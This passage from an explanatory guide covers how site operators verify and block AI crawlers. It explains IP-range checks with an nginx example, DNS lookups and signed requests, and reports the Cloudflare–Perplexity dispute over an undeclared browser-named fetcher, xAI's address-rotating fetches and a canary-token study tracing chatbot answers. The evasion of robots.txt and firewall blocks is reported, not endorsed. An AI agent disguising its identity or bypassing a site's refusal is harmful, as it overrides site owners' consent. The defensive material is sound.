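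The 1 percent is an assumption, and the result would be different for a crawler such as Bytespider, which ignored robots.txt in both 2025 field studies. But before publicly accusing a company, an operator should check the addresses behind the requests in the complaint, because their senders cannot be identified from an average rate at other sites.

### Checking the network address

To check a request, an operator compares its address with the company's published list:

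1. Take the crawler's name and the network address from the log.
2. Download the company's current list for that name. Anthropic has one list for all its bots, while OpenAI has separate lists for GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User.
3. See whether the address falls within one of the listed ranges.

Companies usually write address ranges in a short form, such as 216.73.216.0/22 in Anthropic's list. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, and the "/22" means the first 22 are fixed. The other 10 can vary, which gives 1,024 addresses, from 216.73.216.0 to 216.73.219.255. A request from 216.73.217.40 would pass a check against this range, but one from 216.73.220.1 would fail.

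An operator who admits ClaudeBot and wants to refuse its impostors can do the comparison in nginx:

```
geo $from_anthropic {
    default          0;
    216.73.216.0/22  1;
}
map "$from_anthropic:$http_user_agent" $false_claudebot {
    default           0;
    ~*^0:.*ClaudeBot  1;
}
```

The first block sets `$from_anthropic` to 1 if the visitor's address is in the range. The second puts that digit in front of the user-agent string and looks for a 0 followed by "ClaudeBot", which means that a request using the name came from outside the range. The server can then return a 403 whenever `$false_claudebot` is 1. A real configuration needs every range on Anthropic's list. If the site is behind a CDN, nginx must also read the visitor's original address from a header the CDN adds, because the connection itself comes from the CDN.

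The list also has to be current. PPC Land reports that Apple added 4,656 addresses to Applebot's list in one unannounced update in August 2026. A site still using the old list would have been missing two-thirds of the addresses. Google has updated its lists daily since March 2025. An outdated list could make the nginx rule above refuse the real ClaudeBot, so the rule should exempt robots.txt, like any other blocking rule.

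A failed check does not always prove forgery. Forrester's script has a third result, "unverifiable", for cases such as a list that fails to download. He also treats Perplexity's results as uncertain, because Perplexity has fetched pages from addresses outside its own lists. Of the 36 requests to his site that used its crawler's name, 24 failed the check.

Many large sites and CDNs already seem to make some check of this kind. Chen and colleagues requested pages with an imitation of Claude-User. Sites blocked Anthropic's real fetcher on only 2 percent of the pages they had refused to the imitation. The fetcher skipped another 14 percent, reporting robots.txt or another opt-out as the reason.

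### Checking the hostname

Some companies also let operators verify a crawler through the domain name system (DNS), which links hostnames to network addresses. The check needs two lookups. Suppose a request under CCBot's name comes from 198.51.100.9:

1. A reverse lookup asks which hostname is registered for 198.51.100.9. For the real CCBot, the answer should end in ".commoncrawl.org".
2. A forward lookup asks which address belongs to that hostname. The answer should be 198.51.100.9 again.

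The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can register any hostname for it, including one of Common Crawl's, but only Common Crawl can decide which addresses its hostnames point to. The operator also needs to check the end of the hostname, since "commoncrawl.org.example.net" belongs to the owner of example.net.

Forrester ran reverse lookups on 20 requests that used CCBot's name but came from outside Common Crawl's published address ranges. Four addresses had hostnames that did not belong to Common Crawl, and 16 had no hostname. A missing hostname doesn't prove forgery, so he looked up who owned the addresses and found ordinary rented servers in several countries. He also searched Common Crawl's public index for his site and found no copies in its three latest crawls. He concluded that all 20 requests came from impostors.

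These lookups take time and depend on other servers, so they work better for checking a log than for checking every request as it arrives.

### Signed requests: Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets a crawler prove its identity without relying on network addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. The crawler's owner creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on the owner's website. The crawler signs its requests with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key.

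A signed request for the page about tides contains three extra headers, shown here with dots in place of the long values:

```
GET /tides.html HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Signature-Agent: sig="https://crawler.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=...;expires=...;keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:...:
```

Signature-Agent names the website where the server can find the public key. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and gives when the signature was made, when it expires and which key to use. "@authority" stands for the site's domain, here example.com. The last header contains the signature.

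The server downloads the public key on first use and caches it. It then checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired. A forger who copies ClaudeBot's user-agent string still cannot make a valid signature without the private key, which only Anthropic has.

A forger who copies a whole signed request could reuse it until the signature expires. If the signature covers only the domain, it works for any page on that site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. The crawler can also include the path in the signature, so that it works for only one page.

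A valid signature identifies the website that published the key, but it does not show that the crawler's owner is honest. A scraper can publish keys on its own website, so the operator still has to know which website belongs to which company. Cloudflare handles this by making companies register their keys before it counts their bots as verified. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) also points out that a signature confirms who claims to have sent a request but not what kind of program made it, so an ordinary script could use an AI agent's signed identity.

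Signing requests helps companies that rent cloud servers and share IP address ranges with other customers. Chen and colleagues favour it because smaller crawler operators and researchers could prove who they are without owning IP addresses.

Few crawlers sign their requests so far. Cloudflare proposed the signing scheme in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, sign their requests. Google signs only some Google-Agent requests, calls the signing experimental, and advises operators to keep address and DNS checks as their default. Rijo's list of signers does not include GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot.

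Meta also began signing some requests from its Muse agent and its Meta-WebIndexer crawler around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, according to DataDome findings reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). By the end of the month, only a few of the agent's and crawler's requests carried signatures.

Most sites that check signatures do so through a CDN, but a site can also do it on its own server. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for agreeing terms and payment with crawlers, includes a working prototype of about 550 lines that verifies signatures. The proposal leaves equivalent nginx and Apache modules for others to build.

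### What verification cannot reveal

All three checks test a claim to be a particular crawler. If a training crawler identifies itself as Chrome and comes from an unlisted address, the server has no crawler name to compare with a list or a hostname, and the crawler can leave its requests unsigned. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature gives no information about the sender, including whether it is a person or a program.

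An operator cannot solve this by refusing every unverified visitor, because people's browsers are unverified too. Browsers connect from home and office addresses that no crawler company publishes, and they do not sign requests with Web Bot Auth.

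## Crawlers that give no name: the Perplexity dispute and overloaded open-source hosts

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from web pages, of posing as an ordinary browser when sites refused its named crawlers. Perplexity denied it. A blocklist of crawler names cannot catch a crawler that uses a browser's name. Several open-source projects had already reported heavy traffic from clients that used browser names and whose owners nobody could identify.

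### Cloudflare's test

Perplexity declares two crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. The second fetches pages for users. Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still access their content after they had disallowed both crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them at the firewall.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test in which the company bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that had no public links. Cloudflare disallowed all bots in robots.txt, set firewall rules against Perplexity's two declared crawlers, and asked Perplexity about the domains. The answers included details of the pages.

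According to Cloudflare, a second client appeared when the firewall refused the declared one. It sent the user-agent string of Chrome 124 on a Mac, came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, and kept changing addresses and networks. Cloudflare identified it by a fingerprint based on network signals and machine learning, and estimated that it made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared client. If both figures are right, the undeclared client made between 11 and 23 percent of Perplexity's requests.

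When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped crawling. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the "Disallow" line and sent a block page instead, and no other client made requests in its place.

Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It also added the fingerprint to its rule against AI crawlers, which is available to free customers.

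### Perplexity's reply

Jesse Dwyer, a Perplexity spokesman, called the post a "sales pitch" and said its screenshots "show that no content was accessed". In a second email, he said the bot did not belong to Perplexity (Dataconomy, 2025).

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) attributes the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, an outside service that runs browsers in the cloud. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for specialized tasks, and sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it. By that account, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5 percent of the disputed traffic. The company also complained that Cloudflare had declined to explain its method.

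### What the evidence supports

The new domains are the strongest part of the test. No search index contained their pages and the firewall refused both declared crawlers, so any details in Perplexity's answers must have come through another client. When Cloudflare blocked that client, Perplexity turned to other sources, including other websites, and its answers became less specific. This ties the client to the answers more closely than similar traffic patterns could. Dwyer's statement that nobody accessed any content contradicts this account, and Cloudflare's post contains screenshots and totals but no server logs.

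It is less clear who ran the client. Perplexity admits to using BrowserBase, and the 45,000 daily requests it makes through that service could easily include a few test questions. Even then, Perplexity would have used a contractor to get pages from sites that had refused it. The BrowserBase explanation matters more for the request count, because a fingerprint that recognized BrowserBase's browsers would attribute requests from all of that company's customers to Perplexity. Cloudflare did not publish the fingerprint, so nobody outside Cloudflare can check the count.

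The test also did not show whether Perplexity trained on the pages. Each visit followed a question about the domain, and Perplexity says its user-driven agents neither store pages nor train on them. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest, since it sells bot protection and had launched pay per crawl a month earlier, but that does not explain how details from an unindexed page appeared in an answer.

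xAI has faced the same accusation as Perplexity. In December 2025, Jérôme Segura of DataDome asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to fetch one web page. PPC Land reports that the page received 16 requests from 12 addresses, some on home and mobile networks, and that none identified xAI. Some were falsely labelled as coming from Chrome on a Mac or Safari on an iPhone. DataDome sells bot detection and so has an interest in the result, but the tests of AI fetchers in late 2026 also found xAI spreading its requests across many networks.

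### Is a fetch for one person crawling?

Fast Company Middle East observed that Perplexity defended bypassing robots.txt rather than denying it. Perplexity argues that a crawler collects millions of pages whether or not anyone has asked for them, while an assistant fetches a page to answer a user's question and uses it immediately. It compares its fetcher to a browser or an email program. It warns that if a CDN can refuse assistants, people's access to the web will depend on which tools the CDN approves of.

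Google similarly distinguishes crawlers, which discover and scan websites automatically, from fetchers, which typically make a single request for a user. Under those definitions, Perplexity can reasonably argue that robots.txt, a convention for crawlers, does not cover its fetcher.

The comparison with a browser is weaker. A person using a browser chooses a page and sees it, along with any advertisements, whereas a person who asks an assistant about restaurants chooses only the question, and the assistant picks the sites. One question can also produce many requests, as the Grok test showed. Some companies also keep the pages and reuse them for other users, which starts to resemble a search index. In the late-2026 tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one user's question from a page they had fetched for another.

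Cloudflare treats an ad as a sign that the site's owner wanted a person to see the page (PPC Land, 2026). Since 15 September 2026, it has therefore blocked both agents and training crawlers by default on pages with ads, for domains new to its service.

Even if robots.txt does not apply to a fetch made for one person, that does not justify disguising the crawler. The customers who complained had also blocked Perplexity-User at the firewall. A browser that gets a 403 shows the error to its user, and an assistant could likewise tell its user that the site had refused the request. Daring Fireball (2025) contrasted Perplexity's reply with the result for ChatGPT, which does the same kind of job and stopped when it was refused in the same test.

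### Current policies

OpenAI has since changed the policy that Cloudflare praised. On 9 December 2025, it removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User follows robots.txt, according to PPC Land. Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers in March 2026.

| Company | Fetches pages for users as | Follows robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
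| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes |
| Google | Google-Agent, Google-NotebookLM and others | Generally not |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not |

Anthropic's promise has some outside support from the programmer Simon Willison, who tried Claude's new fetching feature in May 2025 and wrote that it appeared to obey robots.txt (Willison, 2025). Anthropic also says its bots will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. These commitments cover its crawlers and fetchers. Anthropic has separate documentation for Claude-Agent, the browsers it hosts so Claude can carry out tasks for users.

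Each fetcher in the table has a name that a server rule can match. Search Engine Journal makes this point about Google-NotebookLM, which collects pages for users of Google's research tool. PPC Land notes that Google publishes Google-Agent's IP addresses in a separate file from those of its older fetchers, so an operator who also checks addresses needs the right file.

Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?* reports that 15 percent of the 1,000 top websites it tracks had robots.txt rules for the ChatGPT-User fetcher at the end of October 2026. It usually advises against blocking the fetcher, because a site may lose citations in ChatGPT's answers.

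### Disallowed pages in the first half of 2026

TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring, measured how often AI bots requested pages that sites had disallowed. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reported the results in August 2026. On European sites, about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed them by name.

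TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whether or not the bot's owner has promised to avoid such pages. OpenAI currently makes no such promise for ChatGPT-User, so that bot's bypass figure does not show that OpenAI is breaking a promise.

Low bypass numbers for other bots are also hard to interpret. PPC Land points out that a bot can only bypass a rule on a site that has one, so a newer agent may have few recorded bypasses because few sites have heard of it. Only 9 percent of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America. For Perplexity-User, the figures were 13 and 26 percent.

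TollBit's sample included 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Bots ignored robots.txt nearly three times as often at the median European site as at North American sites. TollBit also found far more AI scraping per site in Europe, but Cloudflare and DataDome did not see the same regional gap in bot traffic. A researcher quoted by Digiday suggested that TollBit's mix of customers might explain some of its findings.

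These figures cover only bots that TollBit could identify, so they would not include a crawler that poses as Chrome, the kind at issue in the Perplexity dispute.

### Open-source hosts under load

For organizations that host free software and reference works, the main problem is often the number of requests. They usually want people to copy their material, but they have to pay for the machines and bandwidth.

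Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of compressed files in May, including almost 10 terabytes in a single day. The bandwidth cost more than $5,000. After Read the Docs blocked the bots that Cloudflare classed as AI crawlers, traffic for its downloadable files fell from about 800 to 200 gigabytes a day. Blocking worked well there because known bots caused most of the load.

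Aggressive crawlers were causing dozens of short outages a week at SourceHut, a service where programmers store and share code, its founder, Drew DeVault, wrote in March 2025. He was spending between 20 and 100 percent of his time each week dealing with them. The crawlers used ordinary browsers' names, so blocking by name would not have caught them. They came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly on home networks, and each address made no more than one request in any period he measured, so a limit on requests per address would not have caught them either.

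DeVault blamed companies that train language models. The timing and scale make this plausible, but the purpose of unidentified clients is unknown, and he could not trace most of the requests to a particular company.

The crawlers also requested pages that take a lot of computing to produce. SourceHut can show who last changed each line of a file, which it works out from the project's history when the page is requested. A person might open a few of these pages, but a crawler that follows every link requests one for every file in every project.

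The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described a similar effect in April 2025. It keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers and fetches rarely read pages from its main data centers, which costs more. Crawlers read even the pages that hardly anyone visits, so bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. The bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024.

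Wikimedia found much of this traffic without relying on the names crawlers give. Its engineers noticed that only a fraction of the clients requesting resource-intensive pages ran JavaScript, as a browser normally would. Later in 2025, it investigated a surge of apparently human visits, mostly from Brazil, and concluded that many came from bots built to avoid detection. The bots had hidden a fall in human page views, which were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier once Wikimedia corrected its figures.

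Automated traffic kept growing in 2026. Scraper traffic grew 597 percent in a year, and traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851 percent, according to HUMAN Security figures cited by Fortune (2026). Agent traffic probably started from a small base, since training crawlers still made up 67.5 percent of AI-driven traffic. PPC Land reports that automated requests now outnumber human ones on Cloudflare's network.

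Blocking named crawlers may add to anonymous traffic. Akamai, a large CDN company that sells protection against scrapers, says that when sites block AI bots, demand for the data often shifts and scraper activity begins to rise. An operator can look for this effect by counting requests with browser user agents before and after adding a blocklist.

### Recognizing a client without its name

When the user-agent string is false, operators and bot-protection companies can still fingerprint the client's software, and they do so at several levels.

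A server can sometimes detect a crawler posing as a browser before sending it a page, by checking how it opens an encrypted connection. Before encryption starts, the client sends a message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The list and its order depend on the software, so a simple script that calls itself Chrome often sends a different message from the one Chrome would send.

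A script in the page can also record the screen size, installed fonts, software versions and other browser details, then look for combinations that do not fit together. The third source of evidence is behavior, such as how quickly a visitor moves between pages, types or scrolls.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built small websites to test robots.txt, name filtering, CAPTCHAs, computing puzzles, Cloudflare's free tools and combinations of these. Between January and May 2026, they sent six AI agents and conventional scraping programs to the sites. An agent succeeded only if it submitted a form containing an identifier that the site had generated for that page, so an old copy of the page would not work.

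Some agents got past every defense, but the researchers could still distinguish all six from people, and from one another, by combining fingerprints from the network, the request headers and the browser. Tools meant to hide automation often made agents easier to detect. The comparison with people is limited because the fingerprints of legitimate visitors came from the team's own computers, which cannot represent all the devices that visit a public website.

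In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) focused on behavior. They built a site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Seven AI browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, each completed 1,000 sessions, and 56 students supplied 546 sessions for comparison.

Browser details were of limited use because several agents ran the same browser. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements were much more useful. For example, some agents pasted whole blocks of text at once or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

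Detecting every agent is only half of what an operator needs, because a detector also has to let people through. Wang and colleagues set aside 20 percent of the sessions for testing, which would include about 109 human ones. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on those, its true error rate for people could be as high as 2.7 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/109) ≈ 0.027

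On a site with 100,000 human visits a day, a 2.7 percent error rate would affect 2,700 of them. The real rate may be far lower, but measuring it requires many more people than the study had.

Both studies also tested agents that operate a full browser. A crawler that copies an article and leaves does not type or move a mouse, so the site's operator has less behavior to examine. PPC Land describes other clues from a guide by the detection company WebDecoy. Scrapers often skip the files that control a page's appearance, and they open a new page every 0.5 to 2 seconds, while people take 15 to 90. The timing test would not have helped SourceHut, because each address made only one request. Checking the network fingerprint or whether the client ran a script could still work there.

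### Making every visitor solve a puzzle

Anubis, which Baumann recommends for sites where a name filter is not enough, gives the browser a puzzle instead of trying to identify the visitor. It sends a short text and a script. The browser adds a number to the text and runs the result through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into 64 seemingly random hexadecimal digits. The browser tries new numbers until the output begins with enough zeros. The server checks that number with a single calculation, then sends the page and a cookie that lets the browser skip the puzzle until the cookie expires.

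Each extra zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder, because a hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values. With *d* zeros, a browser needs 16^*d* attempts on average. For four zeros, that is:

16^4 = 65,536

A laptop that makes a million attempts a second would need about 0.07 seconds to solve the puzzle, and an old phone that makes 50,000 a second would need about 1.3 seconds. At the laptop's speed, a scraper that solved a new puzzle for each of a million pages would need about 18 hours on one processor core. That is little computing for a company that trains AI models, and a scraper that keeps its cookie needs even less.

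The calculation is therefore a small obstacle for a well-funded crawler, but running the script is often a larger one. Many bulk scrapers download only the text of a page because running a full browser costs more, so they cannot solve the puzzle. Like a name filter, Anubis is therefore more useful for reducing server load than for keeping a particular page out of a training set.

Codeberg, a nonprofit code host that uses Anubis, reported in August 2025 that crawlers had begun solving the Anubis puzzles. Fayolle and colleagues note that the Anubis documentation recommends combining the puzzles with stronger methods such as fingerprinting.

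### The cost to readers, archives and assistive tools

Ordinary readers don't notice a rule that blocks crawlers by name, but a puzzle or CAPTCHA affects everyone who has to pass it. These checks are now very common. Cloudflare (2026) reports serving 7.6 billion challenges a day, though many of those go to bots.

The puzzle takes longest on slow devices, as the figures above show. People who turn off JavaScript for privacy or use text-only browsers may not get through at all unless the operator offers a different check. Feed readers and other useful programs can have the same problem.

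The Anubis project warns that its software may also block the Internet Archive, whose crawler copies pages for the public record. An operator can exempt the archive, search engines and other welcome crawlers after verifying them by network address or signature. As with any blocking rule, the operator must also exempt the robots.txt file.

Behavioral detection can mistake disabled people for programs. Someone who navigates by keyboard produces no mouse movements, and dictation software may insert a whole sentence at once, as some of the agents in *FP-Agent* did. A detector trained mostly on people who use a mouse and type by hand could block these visitors more often than others. Operators can reduce the harm by offering another way to get through, such as a simple login or an email address for help, before blocking a visitor.

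Hidden links, which operators use to trap crawlers, carry a similar risk. PPC Land repeats WebDecoy's claim that they produce no false positives because people cannot see or click them, but whether that is true depends on how the operator hides the link. A screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind people, normally skips a link that the page marks as not displayed. But it will read out a link that the operator has merely moved off the screen, and a blind reader who follows it could be blocked as a bot.

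The operator can also limit where the checks apply. A code host could require a puzzle only for the line-by-line histories that overload its server, and leave project descriptions and documentation open. Most readers would then never see the puzzle, and archives could still copy the main pages. This protects the server's capacity, but an anonymous crawler could still collect all the unprotected pages.

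## Content that arrives by another route: the canary-token experiment

A site can block every AI crawler that identifies itself, and its content can still appear in a chatbot's answers. The company that owns the chatbot may have obtained the text from a search engine, an archive or a data seller, in which case the site's log shows no visit from that company.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (May 2026), by Steven Seiden, Taein Kim and colleagues, describes a way to trace such text back to the client that collected it. The team included the researchers who led the two 2025 field studies of robots.txt.

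### Twenty websites with changing facts

The researchers bought 20 domains and wrote a website for each about a fictional person or company. Every site had ten gaps in its text. When a new visitor requested the page, the server filled the gaps with randomly chosen names, places, dates or numbers and recorded what it had sent. Two visitors could read the same biography of a painter but see different birthplaces. The researchers call these planted details canary tokens.

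The server treated two visitors as different if their user-agent strings or networks differed. A returning visitor got the same details as before. Each site had 592 different visitors on average, most of them bots.

The team submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, a browser company whose search engine has its own index, and put hidden links to them on four other websites. Two months later, in March and April 2026, it began asking 22 chatbots about the sites. The first question described the person or company and asked for the missing details without revealing any. A follow-up asked whether other versions of the site existed. DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid never returned anything from the sites, which left 18 chatbots to study.

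### Tracing one answer

One of the invented people was a surrealist painter. The researchers gave ChatGPT her name and a short description, then asked for details of her life. ChatGPT answered that she was born in Larrymouth to Briana and Thomas, moved to Karenmouth after school and now lived in South Daisy.

The question contained none of these names, and the team had checked that its characters did not resemble real people. ChatGPT therefore almost certainly had a copy of the page. To find out which crawler had collected it, the researchers looked up each detail in the server's record. If the server had sent Larrymouth, Karenmouth and South Daisy only to OAI-SearchBot, then that crawler had collected the copy behind the answer.

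In the first round of questions, all of ChatGPT's matches (68 tokens from 11 sites) traced back to OAI-SearchBot, and none to ChatGPT-User or GPTBot.

### Excluding chance matches

A chatbot that knows nothing about a site may invent an answer that happens to match a token. The shortest list from which the server drew its details had 4,761 entries. If a chatbot picked one of them at random, it would have a 1 in 4,761 chance of matching a particular visitor's token. But with 592 visitors, each holding a different value, the chance of matching somebody's token is much higher:

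592 / 4,761 ≈ 0.12

A single match is therefore weak evidence, and the researchers ignored any link between a chatbot and a client that rested on only one token. For two invented details to match the same visitor, the chance is about 1 in 38,000:

592 × (1 / 4,761)² ≈ 0.000026

If a chatbot invented all ten details, any of 45 pairs could match, which raises the chance to about 1 in 850 per site. Most of the links rest on far more than two tokens. The two weakest links are both for Solar, a chatbot from the Korean company Upstage, and each rests on two tokens from one site.

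The researchers also discarded three kinds of doubtful match: all numbers, since a chatbot might mention 2024 for other reasons; words that formed part of a longer token, such as "Port" in "West Port"; and any value that the server had accidentally given to two visitors. In the first round, the team excluded 928 of 2,325 tokens, most of them because of these checks.

### Where the chatbots got their pages

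The table combines the results from all rounds of questions.

| Chatbot | Company's own declared crawler | Another company's search crawler | Browser name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | OAI-SearchBot | | |
| Claude (Anthropic) | | Bravebot | |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Bingbot | | |
| Duck.ai (DuckDuckGo) | DuckAssistBot | | |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | Baiduspider | | Chrome |
| Gemini (Google) | Googlebot | | |
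| Granite (IBM) | GranitePlayground | | |
| Grok (xAI) | | Googlebot | Chrome, Safari |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | | Googlebot | Many |
| Llama (Meta) | meta-externalagent, meta-webindexer | | |
| Nova (Amazon) | Amazonbot | | |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Googlebot | |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | | Googlebot | Chrome |
| Reka | | Googlebot | Chrome |
| Solar (Upstage) | | | Chrome, Safari, Firefox, Edge |
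| Step-3 (StepFun) | | Googlebot | |
| Venice | | Bravebot | |
| Vibe (Mistral) | | Bravebot | |

Seven chatbots used only crawlers that their own companies declare, so a server rule could block those crawlers by name. But for Copilot and Gemini, that would mean blocking Bing's or Google's search crawler.

Nine chatbots repeated details that the server had given to another company's search crawler. Claude is the clearest case, because none of the three bots Anthropic documents supplied any of its tokens. In the first round, the server had given all 88 tokens that Claude repeated, from all 20 sites, to Bravebot. This fits *Anthropic Trust Center* (Willison, 2025), which reported a year earlier that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list of outside data processors, and that ten results Claude cited for a search about pelicans exactly matched Brave's. A site that refused ClaudeBot, Claude-User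 and Claude-SearchBot could therefore still appear in Claude's answers.

Every Googlebot visit behind these answers came from Google's network, and the Bravebot visits came from a network whose tokens also appeared in Brave's public search results. This is evidence that the chatbots' own crawlers did not forge the search crawlers' names, which they could in theory have done. Seiden and colleagues conclude that the chatbots took the text from search results.

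It is unclear how Grok, Qwen and the others obtained Google's results. In an August 2025 announcement of a product for AI developers, Brave says that Google does not make its search engine broadly available to other businesses, and that some data sellers scrape results from Google, Bing or Brave. Brave competes with those sellers, but its description would explain the pattern.

Six chatbots used clients with browser names. Kimi's first-round answers contained details linked to 21 different browser-like user-agent strings, and the researchers think it rotates through them, possibly to avoid detection. Two of the strings included "Windows NT 11.0", although browsers on Windows 11 still report "Windows NT 10.0".

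### Can a site refuse Brave?

In early 2026, the user-agent strings in the experiment contained "Bravebot/1.0", so a server rule could have refused those visits. The same rule may not refuse all of Brave's visits. Brave says on its help page about the crawler that it does not advertise a distinct user agent, because some websites admit only Google. The help page and the experiment may differ because Brave uses more than one client or has changed its practice.

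Brave also says it will not crawl a page that Googlebot is not allowed to crawl, but an operator who relies on that promise has to block Google as well. The other option is to add a "noindex" tag to the page, asking search engines not to list it. Brave has to fetch the page again to see the tag, so blocking its crawler at the same time may leave the old copy in the index.

### After the sites closed

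In the second stage, the researchers took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt that disallowed all crawlers to the other ten. They questioned the chatbots one and two weeks later, then restored all the sites and asked again. The table shows how many tokens they counted across all chatbots, excluding doubtful tokens.

| Sites | 1 week closed | 2 weeks closed | 2 weeks after reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
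| Taken offline | 461 | 280 | 707 |
| Closed by robots.txt | 739 | 652 | 790 |

The 280 tokens must have come from stored copies, because the sites were offline. They were about 40 percent of the number after the same sites reopened. For the sites with a new robots.txt, the figure after two weeks was 83 percent.

Twelve of the 18 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, kept returning details both from the offline sites and from those closed by robots.txt. Only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. ERNIE seems to have changed its source. In the first round, it repeated tokens served to a client identifying itself as Chrome, but once the sites closed, it also repeated details served to Baiduspider, Baidu's search crawler. The researchers suggest that ERNIE may fall back on Baidu's index when it cannot reach a page, though they may have missed Baiduspider in the first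 round.

Granite, Llama and Nova returned details from sites whose robots.txt disallowed crawling, but nothing from the offline sites. Their crawlers may have ignored the file, or the companies may have kept earlier copies and stopped using them when a site went down. The tokens cannot show which happened, because a returning visitor got the same details as before, so a token identifies the client that collected a copy but not the date.

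The experiment doesn't show that blocking fails when an operator does it from the start, because no site had a restrictive robots.txt in its first two months. The researchers didn't test a 403 response either. Two weeks is also a short time for a search engine to drop a page.

### From answers to training

These results all concern pages that chatbots looked up to answer a question. They do not show that any company trained a model on the sites, which were only a few months old. Seiden and colleagues suggest that the same method could trace training data if run for longer and on more sites. For now, the evidence about indirect routes into training comes from data sets, companies' own statements and court filings.

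#### Common Crawl

Common Crawl's archive has been a standard source of training text for years. The October 2023 crawl alone contained 3.4 billion pages. In a December 2023 article, Brave named Gopher, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3 among the models whose makers used the archive. An investigation by The Atlantic also named Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as users, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

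A site can keep its pages out of future crawls. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeyed robots.txt on the test sites of Liu and colleagues, and a larger comparison is consistent with this. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) sampled sites from Slovakia's domain registry and checked which appeared in lists drawn from Common Crawl. Of the sites that appeared, 2.94 percent had opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78 percent of those that were missing. Opt-outs that did not mention CCBot were about equally common in both groups, so the difference came from sites that had named it. Of 47 sites using a ready-made Cloudflare robots.txt that blocks CCBot, 46 were missing from the lists.

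Copies that Common Crawl made before a site blocked its crawler, CCBot, stay in its archive. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) notes that Common Crawl's data go back as far as 2008 and that Common Crawl applies an opt-out only at the time of crawling. If a site blocked CCBot in 2024, a company could still train on a copy from 2019.

Getting a copy removed is difficult. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and The Atlantic still found many of them in the archive more than two years later. Common Crawl responded that it had never called the removals "instantaneous or complete" and that it had carried them out as far as was technically possible, as quoted in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. In its own post about the investigation, Common Crawl also denied scraping paywalled material or lying to publishers.

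According to *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026), Digital Content Next, a trade group for US publishers, demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop scraping their content and remove protected material from its data sets. Even if Common Crawl deleted all of this material, that would not remove the copies AI companies have already downloaded.

#### Data collected before the block

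A company's own earlier crawls raise the same problem. The opt-out that Anthropic offers, for example, covers only future material.

A company could apply new opt-outs to data it has already collected. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of an open language model did this by checking sites' current robots.txt files and removing any blocked content from their whole collection, which covered 2013 to 2024. The paper adds that other training sets usually enforce such restrictions only at the moment of crawling, if at all.

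When filtering, the developers treated a site's pages as usable if they could not obtain its robots.txt. A site that returned a 403 to crawlers on every path, including robots.txt, could therefore have stayed in the training set, though two readable lines in that file would have removed it. A server rule leaves no instruction that anyone can apply to pages already copied, which is another reason to keep the "Disallow" lines as well.

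#### Data that another company sells

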